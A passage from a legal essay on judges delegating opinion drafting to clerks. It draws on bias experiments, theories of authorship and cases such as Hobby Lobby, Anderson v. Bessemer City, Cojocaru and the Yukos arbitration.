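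Liu's next experiment is a better test of bias. Three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle and injured one of them, who later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was an official, that the stolen money came from a bribe, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. This information should not have affected the decision.

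One group of judges decided at once, a second wrote brief reasons first, and a third had to wait at least a minute before deciding. The table gives the average sentence in years, the average time the judges took to decide, and their confidence in the decision.

| Procedure | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference | Time (seconds) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 206 | 71.6% |
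| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 322 | 64.4% |
| Wait first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 284 | 65.7% |

The bribe nearly tripled the average sentence when judges decided at once, but had a much smaller effect when they wrote first. Liu also gave the judges a theft case in which half of them learned that the defendant had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Learning of the conviction added about a year to the sentence, whether the judges decided at once or wrote first. So writing reduced the effect of information that the judges were supposed to ignore, but it doesn't seem to have made them ignore everything unfavourable about a defendant.

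The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The experiment had 145 judges in six groups, and the reduction in bias attributed to writing was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The conviction rates didn't differ reliably between the groups.

Judges who waited were about as resistant to the bribe as those who wrote, which is also a problem for the idea that writing is special. Perhaps the judges just needed time to think, in which case a judge who delegates the opinion could get the same benefit by thinking longer before she votes. But the judges who wrote took less than two minutes longer than those who decided at once. An opinion can take weeks and involves looking up authorities, which is how Moreno found her mistake. We can't tell from the experiment whether this longer process does more than a pause.

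Liu's later article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), reports an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, as they do when they leave an opinion to a clerk. Delegation reinforced their biases. That is worse than losing the benefit of writing, since it suggests that judges may decide less carefully when someone else will have to defend the result. Posner had suspected something like this, and in the 1995 article he called delegation "a traditional method of avoiding having to confront the consequences of one's decisions".

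This finding is the most direct evidence against delegation, but it comes from one experiment, and Liu's subjects work in a different legal system from the American judges in this debate. In an American appeals court, the judge may spend days with the clerk's draft, and two colleagues will read it. These steps could remove some of the bias, or they could come too late, because by then the judge has voted and has a finished defence of that vote.

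### Whether a judge's own prose shows the real grounds

Another argument for judges writing their own opinions is that those opinions are more honest, since a clerk has to guess what moved the judge. Posner's link between the unconscious and writing also suggests that a judge's choice of words may reveal something she never told her clerk.

Experiments with judges give little support to the idea that written reasons reveal much. Liu describes a study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant than a sympathetic one, although the difference was legally irrelevant. The judges wrote their own reasons. They wrote about precedent and policy, and none mentioned the defendant's character. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges had a range of legal techniques for justifying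 decisions that improper factors had influenced.

Judges may also leave out influences that are not shameful. In China, judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. In *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that earlier cases nonetheless had a significant influence on the judges' decisions. The judges spent more time reading those cases than reading statutes, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

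Some of these judges were probably hiding what had influenced them, and others may not have known. In Liu's bribe experiment, about 73 per cent of the judges who answered a question about their own practice said their feelings towards the parties never influenced their decisions, or did so only in extreme circumstances.

None of these studies compares an opinion written by a judge with one that a clerk wrote for the same judge. The judge's own opinion could still reveal more, since she knows some things the clerk doesn't. But writing it herself doesn't guarantee that the reasons she gives are the ones that led to her decision. Writing before deciding might help more, because reasons written down by then could at least have affected the result.

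### Whether clerks write longer and more cautious opinions

In his 1993 book *The Lost Lawyer*, Anthony Kronman was more concerned with how clerks affect the law's style and values. According to Oldfather and Peppers, he blamed clerks for longer opinions with more footnotes, more jargon and more tests that require a court to balance many factors. He traced this style to a "combination of hubris and self-doubt" in young lawyers with great responsibility and little experience. He also thought the style would spread, as judges came to admire cleverness more than practical wisdom and law students read opinions that reflected "an image of themselves, clothed in the trappings of authority".

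Supreme Court opinions became longer as clerks took on more of the drafting. But in Rosenthal and Yoon's data, the majority opinions of Scalia and Stevens, who had reputations for doing their own writing, were longer on average than those of Marshall, Brennan and Rehnquist, who delegated. The comparison is rough because these justices served in partly different periods.

Posner offers another explanation for the same style. He says many judges consider long opinions, full of footnotes and phrases like "the instant case", scholarly. They learned to write and value such prose as practicing lawyers. If he is right, a clerk who writes this way may be giving the judge what she wants.

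Kronman's theory also predicts that more experienced clerks will write shorter opinions. But *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments*, a stylometric study of a system in which some clerks have as much legal experience as judges, found that judgments co-signed by the more experienced clerks were longer. The study concludes that delegation doesn't automatically produce less confident prose, though it may do so at the US Supreme Court, where all the clerks are relatively inexperienced.

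Kronman's complaint about balancing tests matters more here than the length of opinions, which by itself has little to do with whether a decision is sound. Balancing tests make it easier to write an opinion for almost any result. Moreno's clerk can't use a rule that voids any notice more than a week late against a landlord who was three days late. But if courts must weigh the length of the delay, the tenant's hardship, the landlord's good faith and all the other circumstances, he can write an opinion for either side.

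## When a draft by someone else states the judge's reasons

A reader who learned that Judge Moreno's clerk had found the missing signature might ask whether the opinion states her reasons. One answer is that the opinion is the court's act, so it doesn't matter who drafted it. Another is that Moreno makes the reasons hers by reading the draft and endorsing it. A stricter view is that reasoning is a judge's job, and she can't delegate it to a clerk any more than she can delegate her vote.

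### Speaking, composing and being committed

These answers conflict partly because "the judge's reasons" can mean several things. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) found the everyday idea of a speaker crude too, and split it into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author chooses the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish. In ordinary conversation we assume that one person fills all three roles, but different people can fill them, as in Goffman's example of an interpreter translating a speech as it is delivered. The interpreter does the talking, the person giving the speech is committed to its words, and a speechwriter often wrote them.

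When Moreno reads her opinion aloud in court, she is both the animator and the principal. Her clerk is mostly the author, a role that can be divided in a judge's chambers because Goffman's author chooses both what to say and how to say it. If Moreno had rewritten her clerk's draft but kept his argument, they would have shared the role.

Goffman describes the principal as someone "whose beliefs have been told" and also as someone who is committed to what the words say, but a person can fit one description without fitting the other. A minister who reads out a speech that he privately thinks foolish has committed himself without telling anyone his beliefs. A judge who signs an opinion she hasn't read has done something similar. Much of the disagreement about clerks is over whether a judge's commitment is enough, or whether the opinion must also express what she thinks.

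### The opinion as the court's act

On the institutional view, commitment is enough. Moreno holds an office that lets her decide cases, and her clerk doesn't. Justice Marshall used to remind his clerks that President Johnson had nominated him, not them, and that the Senate had confirmed him. Dane quotes two law professors, Paul Kahn and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who argue that a clerk isn't the author even if she wrote every word, because authorship is "a social practice of accountability" rather than the act of drafting.

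This view explains how opinions work once a court has issued them. Appeals courts often send a case back "for proceedings consistent with this opinion". Re (2024) points out in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that the meaning of such a judgment depends on the accompanying opinion. The trial judge has to follow the text and cannot find out who wrote which paragraph.

The institutional view also explains how several judges can share one opinion. In Cooper v. Aaron, a 1958 case about school desegregation, all nine justices signed the opinion to show they were united against Southern resistance. According to Dane, Justice Brennan was mainly responsible for the successive drafts. If an opinion stated only its writer's reasons, Cooper would state only one justice's reasons, or perhaps his clerks'. The same problem would arise in almost every appeal, since Moreno's two colleagues on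 the panel join opinions that neither of them wrote.

But on the institutional view, an opinion that no judge had read would also be acceptable. Suppose all three judges in the eviction case had signed the clerk's draft without opening it. It would still be the court's opinion, and trial judges would still have to follow it. But the explanation the landlord received for losing would be an argument that none of the judges had considered.

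Re explains why that is troubling. A lawyer or professor can often think of a good justification for a decision that a court left unexplained, but unexplained decisions still make people uneasy because they expect the deciding court itself to produce an adequate justification. Under the institutional view, we know whose name is on the justification and who must obey it, but not what the judges have to do with a clerk's draft before they can honestly offer it as theirs.

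### Speechwriters, legislative drafters and ghostwriters

Dane asks why anyone minds that clerks draft opinions, when other officials rely on staff openly. The Constitution uses the same verb for all three branches of government, vesting the executive power in a President just as it vests the judicial power in the courts. But Presidents rely on about four million employees, and nobody thinks they should do all that work themselves.

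Presidential speechwriters are the executive branch's closest match to law clerks. Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's farewell address, and its authorship was not fully settled for about fifty years. Until the middle of the twentieth century, people still argued about whether Presidents should use speechwriters. Now the White House lists speechwriters among its staff, and they publish memoirs about the job. Dane explains the difference from clerks by saying that "President" in the Constitution partly means the whole executive organisation headed by one person, while "judge" has much less of that double meaning.

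Legislators are a harder comparison because, like judges, they produce formal legal texts. Members of Congress usually leave the drafting of their bills to their staff and to specialists such as the Office of Legislative Counsel, and Dane thinks no reasonable observer would want them to stop.

He tentatively suggests two reasons why judges might be different. The first is expertise. A member of Congress need not be a lawyer, so it makes sense to ask a specialist to turn a policy into a statute. But a judge is the same kind of specialist as her clerk, so Moreno already has the skill she is asking her clerk to use.

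The other reason is that, on a common view, legislators exercise political will and judges exercise legal reason. A senator who decides that landlords must sign eviction notices has done his job when he votes, and the drafter only has to give effect to his choice. A judge's job is to reason about the law, and on this view the opinion is that reasoning, so if Moreno votes and leaves the opinion to her clerk, she has done only part of her job.

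Dane then looks at ghostwriting outside government, which most readers accept in celebrity memoirs but not in scholarship. Lisa Lerman, a law professor, argues that professors who publish their research assistants' prose as their own do something close to plagiarism, even with the assistants' consent. The harms she lists include "delegation of thinking" and "deception of the reader". Critics make similar complaints about ghostwriting in medical research, even though one might expect the results to matter more than the prose there. Dane doesn't think opinions are quite like either speeches or scholarly articles, but he admits that the complaint about delegated thinking "cuts close to the bone".

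Lerman's two complaints need different remedies. If every opinion named the clerk who drafted it, as a few of Judge Shadur's did, readers would no longer be deceived. But disclosure wouldn't make the judge do more of the thinking.

### Whether a judge can delegate reasoning

The argument that judges can't delegate reasoning is more persuasive when applied to a whole career than to a single case. We expect a judge's views to develop over the years as she works through problems. If dozens of clerks draft her opinions, the single reasoning mind, in Dane's words, "shatters like a broken window". Re makes a related point about character. A judge can get courteous opinions by telling her clerks to be courteous, but she can't become a more courteous person that way. She may become one by writing courteous opinions herself, holding back the snide remarks each time.

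Dane then qualifies the argument, because he thinks it divides will from reason too sharply. Legislators also try to work out what the law should be, and what they decide depends on the exact words of the statute. Judges are partly creative, and an opinion may be a justification or reconstruction of the judge's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Dane thinks the truth is somewhere between the view that only the result matters and the view that every turn of phrase is part of judicial reasoning.

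Judges who join a colleague's opinion also pose a problem for the strict view. If a judge could have only the reasons she composed herself, Moreno's colleagues could never share hers. A defender could reply that they are judges too, who heard the argument, discussed the case, and could have written separately. That is true, but it changes the test from whether a judge composed the reasoning to how carefully she considered it, and Moreno can consider her clerk's reasoning just as carefully.

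Judges also take arguments from lawyers all the time. If the tenant's lawyer had pointed out the missing signature, nobody would say Moreno lacked her own reason for reversing. Courts do worry, however, about judges who copy a party's text wholesale.

The strict view is right that a judge who delegates the writing loses whatever she would have learned by doing it. That loss is sometimes serious, but it doesn't mean the reasons in the draft can't become hers.

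### Reasons a judge had, accepted or only signed

Moreno voted as she did because the notice was late. When she read the draft, she accepted a second reason, the missing signature. Suppose the draft also has a footnote stating that a typed name doesn't count as a signature, and that she skimmed it without taking it in. She then signed the opinion without ever accepting that reason. The published opinion gives the missing signature and the footnote's reason under her name, but it omits the late notice, which was her reason for voting.

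A judge can also have a reason and use someone else's words to state it. Aldisert (2004), a senior federal appeals judge, wrote to a rules committee to oppose a proposal about citing unpublished opinions. He said that a letter by his colleague Alex Kozinski "summarizes my feelings", and he copied out its opening paragraph. Kozinski wrote the paragraph, but it also states Aldisert's view. Moreno would be in much the same position if she outlined an argument in detail and her clerk wrote it up.

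Re calls opinions that clerks draft "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes and the judge then officially endorses. He compares a judge's chambers to an artist's studio, where a master supervises the apprentices' work and then signs it. The term covers both the argument that Moreno accepted and the footnote that she only signed, since she ratified the whole text.

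Rehnquist set a more demanding standard, saying that a justice must control the explanation as well as the outcome. Yet he also confirmed that his published opinions were sometimes "relatively unchanged" from his clerks' drafts, as SCOTUSblog reports. These statements can be consistent, since a judge may read every line of a draft and find nothing to correct. But we can't tell from the number of changes whether she read it, so we have to ask how she reviewed the draft and what she could have changed.

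#### Reading and understanding

A judge who hasn't read a draft can't have accepted its arguments. She may trust her clerk, perhaps with good reason, but then she has accepted only that he is reliable.

She also has to understand what she reads. Suppose a patent case depends on how a plastic hardens. Moreno can follow each sentence of her clerk's explanation but can't tell whether it answers the losing side's chemist, so she doesn't know whether to believe it. To understand an argument well enough to accept it, she should be able to explain why the best objection to it fails and have some idea of what the argument would require in the next case.

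Few judges could do this for every sentence, but they don't need to, because a judge can adopt part of a text. In the leaflet case, the judge might understand and approve the clerk's test for bans without noticing that the draft also makes it easier for occasional visitors to sue. She has then adopted the test but only signed the ruling on standing. Other courts will follow both, so judges have good reason to read most closely the parts of a draft that will affect other people's cases.

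#### Being able to reject the draft

A judge's signature on a draft is weak evidence that she agrees with its reasons if she couldn't have refused to sign. She always has the legal right to refuse, but in practice she needs time and an alternative to the draft. If a draft arrives the night before it is due, and refusing it would delay a dozen other cases, she may sign an argument that she would have sent back a week earlier.

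Moreno also needs to know what might be wrong with the draft. If the clerk plays down a contrary precedent, she is free to reject the draft but knows of no reason to. A judge can therefore lose control of an explanation without anyone putting pressure on her. She can protect herself by asking the clerk for the strongest argument against his draft, or by rereading the losing side's brief after the draft.

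#### Answering for it

Finally, the judge must be willing to answer for the text. She defends it to her colleagues, takes the blame if a higher court reverses, and in later cases either follows it or explains why she has changed her mind. Shadur accepted this when he thanked Dennis Devine for his draft and added that any errors were the "sole responsibility" of the court. Marshall, by contrast, supposedly disowned his opinion on privacy by attributing it to a former clerk. If the story is true, he was not standing by an opinion that bound every other court in the country.

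None of this guarantees that the judge is sincere. She may understand a weak argument and still sign it because a colleague insists on it. But she could do the same in an opinion she wrote herself, so this lack of candour does not depend on who wrote the draft. Re imagines an angry judge who always asks someone else to make his opinions calm and courteous, and becomes a popular symbol of collegiality. Re thinks this could even do some good. The judge has adopted the courteous text, but readers who take it as evidence of his temper will be wrong.

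The table shows how the three views apply to four things Moreno might do with a draft.

| What Moreno does | Is it the court's opinion? | Has she adopted the reasons? | Did she do the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines the argument, has the clerk write it up and checks the draft | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Checks and accepts an argument that the clerk found | Yes | Yes | Only in checking it |
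| Approves a technical passage that she can't assess | Yes | No | No |
| Signs without reading | Yes | No | No |

The institutional view is weak because it treats all four alike. Under the strict view, the second row would be objectionable, although judges deal with lawyers' arguments that way every day. Adoption puts the line between the second row and the third, which is the most sensible place. But the second row also has a less obvious difficulty, because Moreno may already have voted for another reason.

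### A better argument than the one that moved the vote

When Moreno read the draft about the missing signature, she agreed with it. She has adopted it, since she could have sent it back and would defend it if anyone asked. But she had voted to reverse before she knew the signature was missing, so that can't have caused her vote.

But a vote in conference isn't final, so we can also ask why Moreno still supports reversal when she signs. Suppose her clerk had told her that the argument about the late notice fails and that the landlord did sign. She might have gone back to her colleagues and said that the tenant should lose, or she might have told the clerk to find another argument for reversal.

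In the eviction case as it happened, nobody could tell whether the judge let the result depend on the draft's argument or agreed with the argument but would have kept the result without it. Either way, she would cast the same vote, sign the same draft, and be able to explain it well. The reasons support her decision only if she is able to give up the result as well as the draft when the argument fails.

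This test can be made too strict. A judge may have two good arguments for reversing, and she should keep her vote if only one of them fails. The test should be whether she would still vote to reverse if she came to think that all of them failed. If she would, she has some other reason for her vote, perhaps sympathy for the tenant or embarrassment at changing her mind in front of colleagues.

Re distinguishes two ways an explanation can be accurate. It can be accurate about what caused the result or about whether the result is justified. If the statute requires a signature and the notice lacks one, the opinion about the missing signature is accurate in the second way, whichever judge signed it. The landlord can check this himself, but no one can tell from the text whether the judge would have changed her vote.

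A judge who writes alone can also find a better argument after she has voted, but she usually finds it because the first one failed. Moreno's clerk may have given her the missing signature without mentioning the precedent that excuses short delays. She would then have properly adopted the reason in the opinion without learning that her original reason was wrong, and she might rely on that reason in the next eviction case. A clerk can prevent this with a short note explaining why he changed the ground.

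### Why courts ignore drafting history

Courts don't investigate what a judge did with a draft, however much it matters. When judges interpret a statute, many look at committee reports and other records of how the legislature passed it. Dane describes a 1999 article by Adrian Vermeule, a law professor, who pointed out that judges don't read opinions this way. They don't ask what the author privately intended or consult discussions within or between chambers. Dane calls opinions "black boxes". If Moreno's conference notes became public, a lawyer in a later eviction case couldn't use them to argue that the decision was really about lateness.

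One explanation is that there are usually no records available to consult, since people in chambers rarely leak and private papers come out years later, if at all. Dane doubts that this is the full explanation, because judges would probably produce such records promptly if they thought the records mattered for interpretation.

Some detailed records do exist. *Piercing the Veil* presents Brennan's private account of Regents of the University of California v. Bakke, the 1978 case on race in university admissions. It describes the justices trying to persuade one another and reports that Marshall regarded some of Justice Powell's writing in the case as racist. This is valuable to a historian, but under the convention Vermeule describes, a court deciding what Bakke requires would not consider it.

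Sometimes a clerk who was present when a judge wrote an opinion later interprets it as a judge. John Roberts was one of Rehnquist's clerks in 1981, when Rehnquist wrote the Court's opinion in Dames & Moore v. Regan, about claims against Iran. Decades later, as Chief Justice, Roberts disputed Justice Ginsburg's account of that decision in Bank Markazi v. Peterson, another case about Iranian money. Readers may be tempted to give his reading extra weight because he was there.

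But it isn't clear how much Roberts contributed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the journalist Joan Biskupic, who writes that Roberts "helped produce" the opinion and that Rehnquist and his clerks had a first draft within two days. It also cites the reporter Lyle Denniston, who thought Roberts probably had "minimal" input because time was so short. A court that follows the convention doesn't have to settle this, because it judges Roberts's reading by the support he can find for it in the text.

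The convention makes sense because the other justices who joined Rehnquist's opinion adopted only the text he sent them. Most of them probably never heard what he and his clerks had said to one another while writing it. If later courts used those conversations to interpret the opinion, they would be giving it a meaning that a majority had never agreed to.

### Justice Brennan's view in Hobby Lobby

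Readers do look at one fact from outside the text, the name at the top of the opinion. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide whether for-profit companies could claim protection under a federal law on religious freedom. Ginsburg, dissenting, thought they couldn't. She cited a 1987 opinion in which Brennan, in a case about a church's non-profit activities, suggested that non-profit status makes it more plausible that an organisation's purposes are religious.

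The majority replied that Ginsburg had misread Brennan. He had recognised the religious rights of a business in a 1961 dissent, in a case about a kosher supermarket and Sunday closing laws, so they thought his 1987 opinion couldn't mean that businesses have no such rights. Dane observes that this argument, which links opinions 26 years apart, requires "a strong assumption that the same reasoning mind was at work in both cases".

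The evidence about Brennan's chambers makes that assumption doubtful. Wermiel reports in *Justice Brennan and His Law Clerks* that Brennan employed more than a hundred clerks over 34 terms, and that they drafted many important opinions. His clerks in 1987 were different people from his clerks in 1961. If a 1987 clerk drafted the passage about non-profit organisations without thinking of the supermarket case, the two texts may be consistent only by chance.

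The institutional view doesn't help here because neither of Brennan's opinions was the act of the Court. His 1987 opinion was a concurrence and his 1961 opinion was a dissent. Both sides in Hobby Lobby cared about them because they were Brennan's.

The majority's argument can be defended if it is about what Brennan was committed to rather than what he remembered. He put his name to both opinions, so readers can fairly look for an interpretation that makes them consistent, just as we hold a company to two contracts even if different lawyers drafted them. But this defence shows only that Brennan could have been called on to reconcile the two opinions, which doesn't mean he ever did so in his own mind.

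Dane thinks legal readers depend on judges' names in much larger ways. For decades the justices argued about whether the Bill of Rights, which originally restrained only the federal government, also binds the states. Justice Black thought all of it did, while Justices Frankfurter and Harlan thought only the most fundamental parts did. Dane finds the modern law hard to understand except as the outcome of a long debate between particular people.

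Dane compares this with literature. Critics who don't care what Shakespeare intended still read each play in the light of the others, and they would read the plays differently if they learned that each had a different ghostwriter. He asks whether clerks' work should similarly change how we read judges, and he doubts it, though he isn't sure.

He is probably right about a judge's broad positions. Brennan could have kept his clerks' drafts in line with his views on religious freedom for 34 terms without writing any of them, by rejecting those that departed from his views. Inferences from a single phrase are much weaker, because the exact wording is the part of an opinion that a judge is most likely to have signed without considering. The dispute in Hobby Lobby was partly about how much to read into two sentences.

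### Kozinski's objection to citing unpublished opinions

Kozinski thought even this limited trust was misplaced for most of his court's decisions. His 2004 letter, which Aldisert borrowed from, was about unpublished opinions, which don't bind later courts. Clerks often draft these, as do staff attorneys, who work for the whole court rather than one judge. In the letter's harshest passage, which Dane quotes, Kozinski wrote that such an opinion contains only the result and a clerk's or staff attorney's explanation of it, and he called citing it for anything more "a particularly subtle and insidious form of fraud".

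He was saying that the judges had adopted the result but had only signed the wording. He was well placed to know this about his own court, though he was also arguing for a rule that would spare its judges work. The court sent these opinions to the parties to explain why they had won or lost. If he was right, it is hard to see why an explanation should be good enough for the person who lost the case but fraudulent when a lawyer quotes it to another judge.

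Kozinski could answer that the losing party mainly needs the principal ground, which the judges may well have considered, while a lawyer looking for support in another case will seize on an odd phrase or an apparent departure from precedent, which the judges probably passed over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Citing unpublished opinions* defends a middle course of this kind. It argues that courts should be able to give a reasoned decision that is "not so carefully worded that it deserves to be precedent". Otherwise, they might stop explaining these decisions to the parties, and judges and their staff would lose the discipline of working out the reasons.

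Kozinski's side lost. In *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, Alito (2004), then an appeals judge and the committee's chairman, told the committee above his that his own had approved what he called "the controversial rule". A uniform rule allowing lawyers to cite these opinions replaced the federal appeals courts' separate rules on 1 December 2006, according to Gant (2006). Lawyers may now quote a sentence that no judge weighed, and the next judge has to decide how much to rely on it without knowing who wrote it or how closely anyone read it.

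## Legal rules on reasons written by parties, secretaries and agency lawyers

Courts don't ask what a judge did with her clerk's draft, but they have had to ask about drafts by other people. A losing party may complain that the winner's lawyer wrote the judge's findings, or that an assistant wrote an arbitration award. People who challenge a government agency may complain that its lawyers thought of its reasons only after the lawsuit began. In most of these cases, the court presumes that the decider thought independently unless the challenger proves otherwise. Courts are stricter with agencies in that they don't let an agency defend its decision with reasons it gave only afterwards.

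### Findings by the winner's lawyers

The US Supreme Court case *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) arose from the hiring of a recreation director in a North Carolina town. Eight people applied, including Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only woman. The four men on the selection committee chose a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education, while the committee's only woman voted for Anderson. Anderson sued for sex discrimination.

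After a two-day trial, the judge sent a short memorandum announcing that Anderson had won and giving the main reasons. He asked her lawyers to write more detailed findings of fact consistent with it. Their draft fills 24 pages of the printed record. The city answered with 12 pages of objections, and Anderson's lawyers replied with 7 pages. The judge then issued his findings.

The regional appeals court had often condemned judges who announce a decision and leave the winning party to write the findings. It said the way this judge had worked justified examining the case more closely. It rejected three of his most important findings and ruled for the city.

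How closely the findings were examined mattered because appeals courts normally have to accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous". If the evidence supports two views, the trial judge's choice stands. The Supreme Court thought a judge could reasonably have found either candidate better qualified, so Anderson won under the ordinary standard but could well have lost under a stricter one.

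The Supreme Court gave two reasons for applying the ordinary standard. The general one is that findings are the court's even if the judge adopts them word for word from a party. The Court had taken the same position in 1964, in a passage that a federal appeals court quotes in *Ramey Construction Company Inc*. It wrote that findings a judge adopts this way are "formally his", though "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind". This position applies the institutional view of a judicial opinion to a text written by one side's lawyer.

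The Court's other reason was that this judge had supplied the framework himself, had let the city respond at length, and had issued final findings that differed considerably from the lawyers' draft in organisation and content. The Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were his "own considered conclusions".

The two courts disagreed about the timing of the judge's request for findings. The appeals court objected that he had made it after announcing the result, and the Supreme Court agreed that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But a judge who has already written down his main conclusions can check the lawyers' draft against them. Exaggeration is a greater danger in details that his memorandum didn't cover.

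A remark by the woman on the committee could have been one such detail. Anderson said the committee had asked whether her husband approved of her applying. The committee member testified that she had also made a "comment" to the successful man about his new bride's reaction. The trial judge found that this was a joke, so only Anderson had been asked the question seriously. The Supreme Court deferred to him because only a trial judge hears a witness's tone of voice. That reason is sound if the judge himself heard the comment as a joke, but much weaker if Anderson's lawyer supplied the interpretation and the judge accepted it. The findings about these interview questions were among those that differed most from the lawyers' draft, which is some evidence that he had thought about them himself.

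Other courts have been more suspicious. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), a Massachusetts court held that findings without a "badge of personal analysis" by the trial judge need stricter scrutiny on appeal. The Eighth Circuit warned in *Jones v. International Paper Company* that a judge who doesn't analyse the facts personally is more likely to overlook important evidence.

### A judgment copied from the plaintiffs

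The trial judge in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013, copied far more. After an earlier caesarean section, Monica Cojocaru tried to give birth naturally to her second child. Her uterus ruptured, and her son Eric suffered permanent brain damage. After a 30-day trial, the judge held the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million.

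According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs (87 per cent) almost word for word, without acknowledging it, from the closing submissions of the plaintiffs, who won. He wrote 40 paragraphs in his own words and combined copied text with his own in the other seven.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting. According to Turnham (2011) in *Case Law Update*, the majority held that the reasons could not be taken to represent the judge's own analysis. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed.

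The Supreme Court of Canada presumes that judges do what they have sworn to do, which includes considering the evidence with an open mind. Anyone who wants a judgment set aside for copying must rebut this presumption with "cogent evidence", according to the summary in the Court's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013). The evidence must be enough for a reasonable person who knew the circumstances to conclude that the judge did not think about the facts, arguments and issues and decide them independently and impartially. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* lists some of the factors a court should consider, including the complexity of the case, what and how much the judge copied, and the role of the copied text in the reasons as a whole.

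The Court held that copying matters only as evidence that the reasons aren't the judge's, and did not treat it as plagiarism. Readers don't expect a judgment to be original, and a judge who names the source of a paragraph may still not have thought about what the paragraph says.

In this case the Court treated the judge's disagreements with the text he had copied as evidence that he had thought independently. He had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main submissions, awarded a different amount from the one they requested and stated his final conclusions in his own words. However, such changes are not a reliable sign of careful reading, here or in a clerk's draft, because a careless judge could reduce the damages and still copy the rest.

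The Court left open the possibility that copying could be enough. For example, if a judge copied a passage that relied on a witness who withdrew her testimony on the last day of the trial, and never mentioned the defendant's answer to the main claim, a reasonable person could conclude that the judge had not followed the case. A judge can also copy from both sides and still fail to explain the decision. ABlawg contrasts Cojocaru with University of Alberta v. Chang (2012), in which a judge pasted together passages from both sides' submissions and the Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a rehearing.

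In Cojocaru, the Supreme Court accepted that the judge had made up his own mind, but it then reviewed his decision for ordinary errors and found so many that it dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against four of the five defendants. One doctor remained liable, for not properly explaining the risks of a natural birth. Several of the errors were about causation. For example, the judge had found that the nurse should have reacted sooner, but this would not have saved Eric from brain damage because no operating room with an anaesthetist was free in time.

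The Court treated these errors as separate from the copying. Legally they are, since a judge can think independently and still be wrong. But the copying may have contributed to them. A plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to point out a gap in causation, and having to explain in his own words how a faster nurse would have helped might have led the judge to notice that she couldn't have helped.

### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

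Parties to an arbitration choose the private judges who decide their case, and usually agree to accept the decision. A party could therefore object more strongly to an assistant writing the reasons, because the party didn't choose the assistant.

In 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, a bankrupt Russian oil company. It was the largest award in the history of international arbitration. The shareholders had claimed that the government destroyed the company to take its assets and remove its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a political rival. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards. One of its grounds, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* (2015), was that the arbitrators had not done their job personally, because their assistant had played a significant part in analysing the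 evidence, deliberating and drafting.

The tribunal had introduced the assistant, a lawyer named Valasek, as a contact for the parties' enquiries. In *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, Puertas and Álvarez describe Russia's evidence that he did more than this. He billed 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, while the arbitrators billed an average of 1,661. Two secretaries billed another 5,232 hours between them, so Russia argued that Valasek could hardly have spent his time on administration.

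Russia also hired two linguists, Chaski and Daelemans, who used software to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. They examined the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and the amount of damages. Both were more than 95 per cent certain that Valasek had written a large part of these chapters. Chaski estimated his share at no less than 60 to 70 per cent, and Daelemans at no less than 41 per cent. These minimums don't contradict each other, but the gap between them shows that the method can't measure his share precisely.

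In 2016 the district court annulled the awards for a different reason, that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate. The Court of Appeal of The Hague reversed that decision in 2020 and had to consider Valasek's role. It held that Russia had not shown that he took part in making the decisions, even if he had written much of the awards, and it left open whether the linguists were right. The court said linguists could identify the likely writer of a passage but not "whether that author wrote that text on his own authority" or on instructions from someone who took responsibility for it. Stylometric studies of American clerks have the same limit.

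The court rejected Russia's claim that an assistant may summarise the arguments in memoranda but may not write the decisive parts of an award. It thought the important question was whether the arbitrators had checked the text for correctness and completeness, whatever its form. Russia had not argued that they accepted Valasek's drafts uncritically. The violation would have been serious if they had delegated the substantive decisions to him or given him final responsibility for part of the awards.

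The court was not persuaded by the hours Valasek worked either, since organising the material in so large a case takes a long time. It accepted that the tribunal should have told the parties more about his work, but did not think this failure serious enough to annul the awards.

The court was right that a person can draft a text without deciding anything, but a losing party can rarely prove that arbitrators failed to check a draft. Russia asked for a rough description of what Valasek had done, and the institution administering the case refused because the tribunal's deliberations were confidential. The court held that the refusal was not an admission that he had taken part in them. Puertas and Álvarez consider the decision sound but acknowledge that some people may think it demands evidence a challenger can hardly obtain. They suggest that tribunals describe their assistants' tasks to the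 parties in general terms, which they think is possible without revealing the deliberations.

An English court was similarly tolerant in P v Q (2017), which Puertas and Álvarez cite. It held that an arbitrator can even ask for a secretary's views on the substance of a decision and still decide personally, especially if the arbitrator is an experienced judge used to hearing suggestions from junior assistants.

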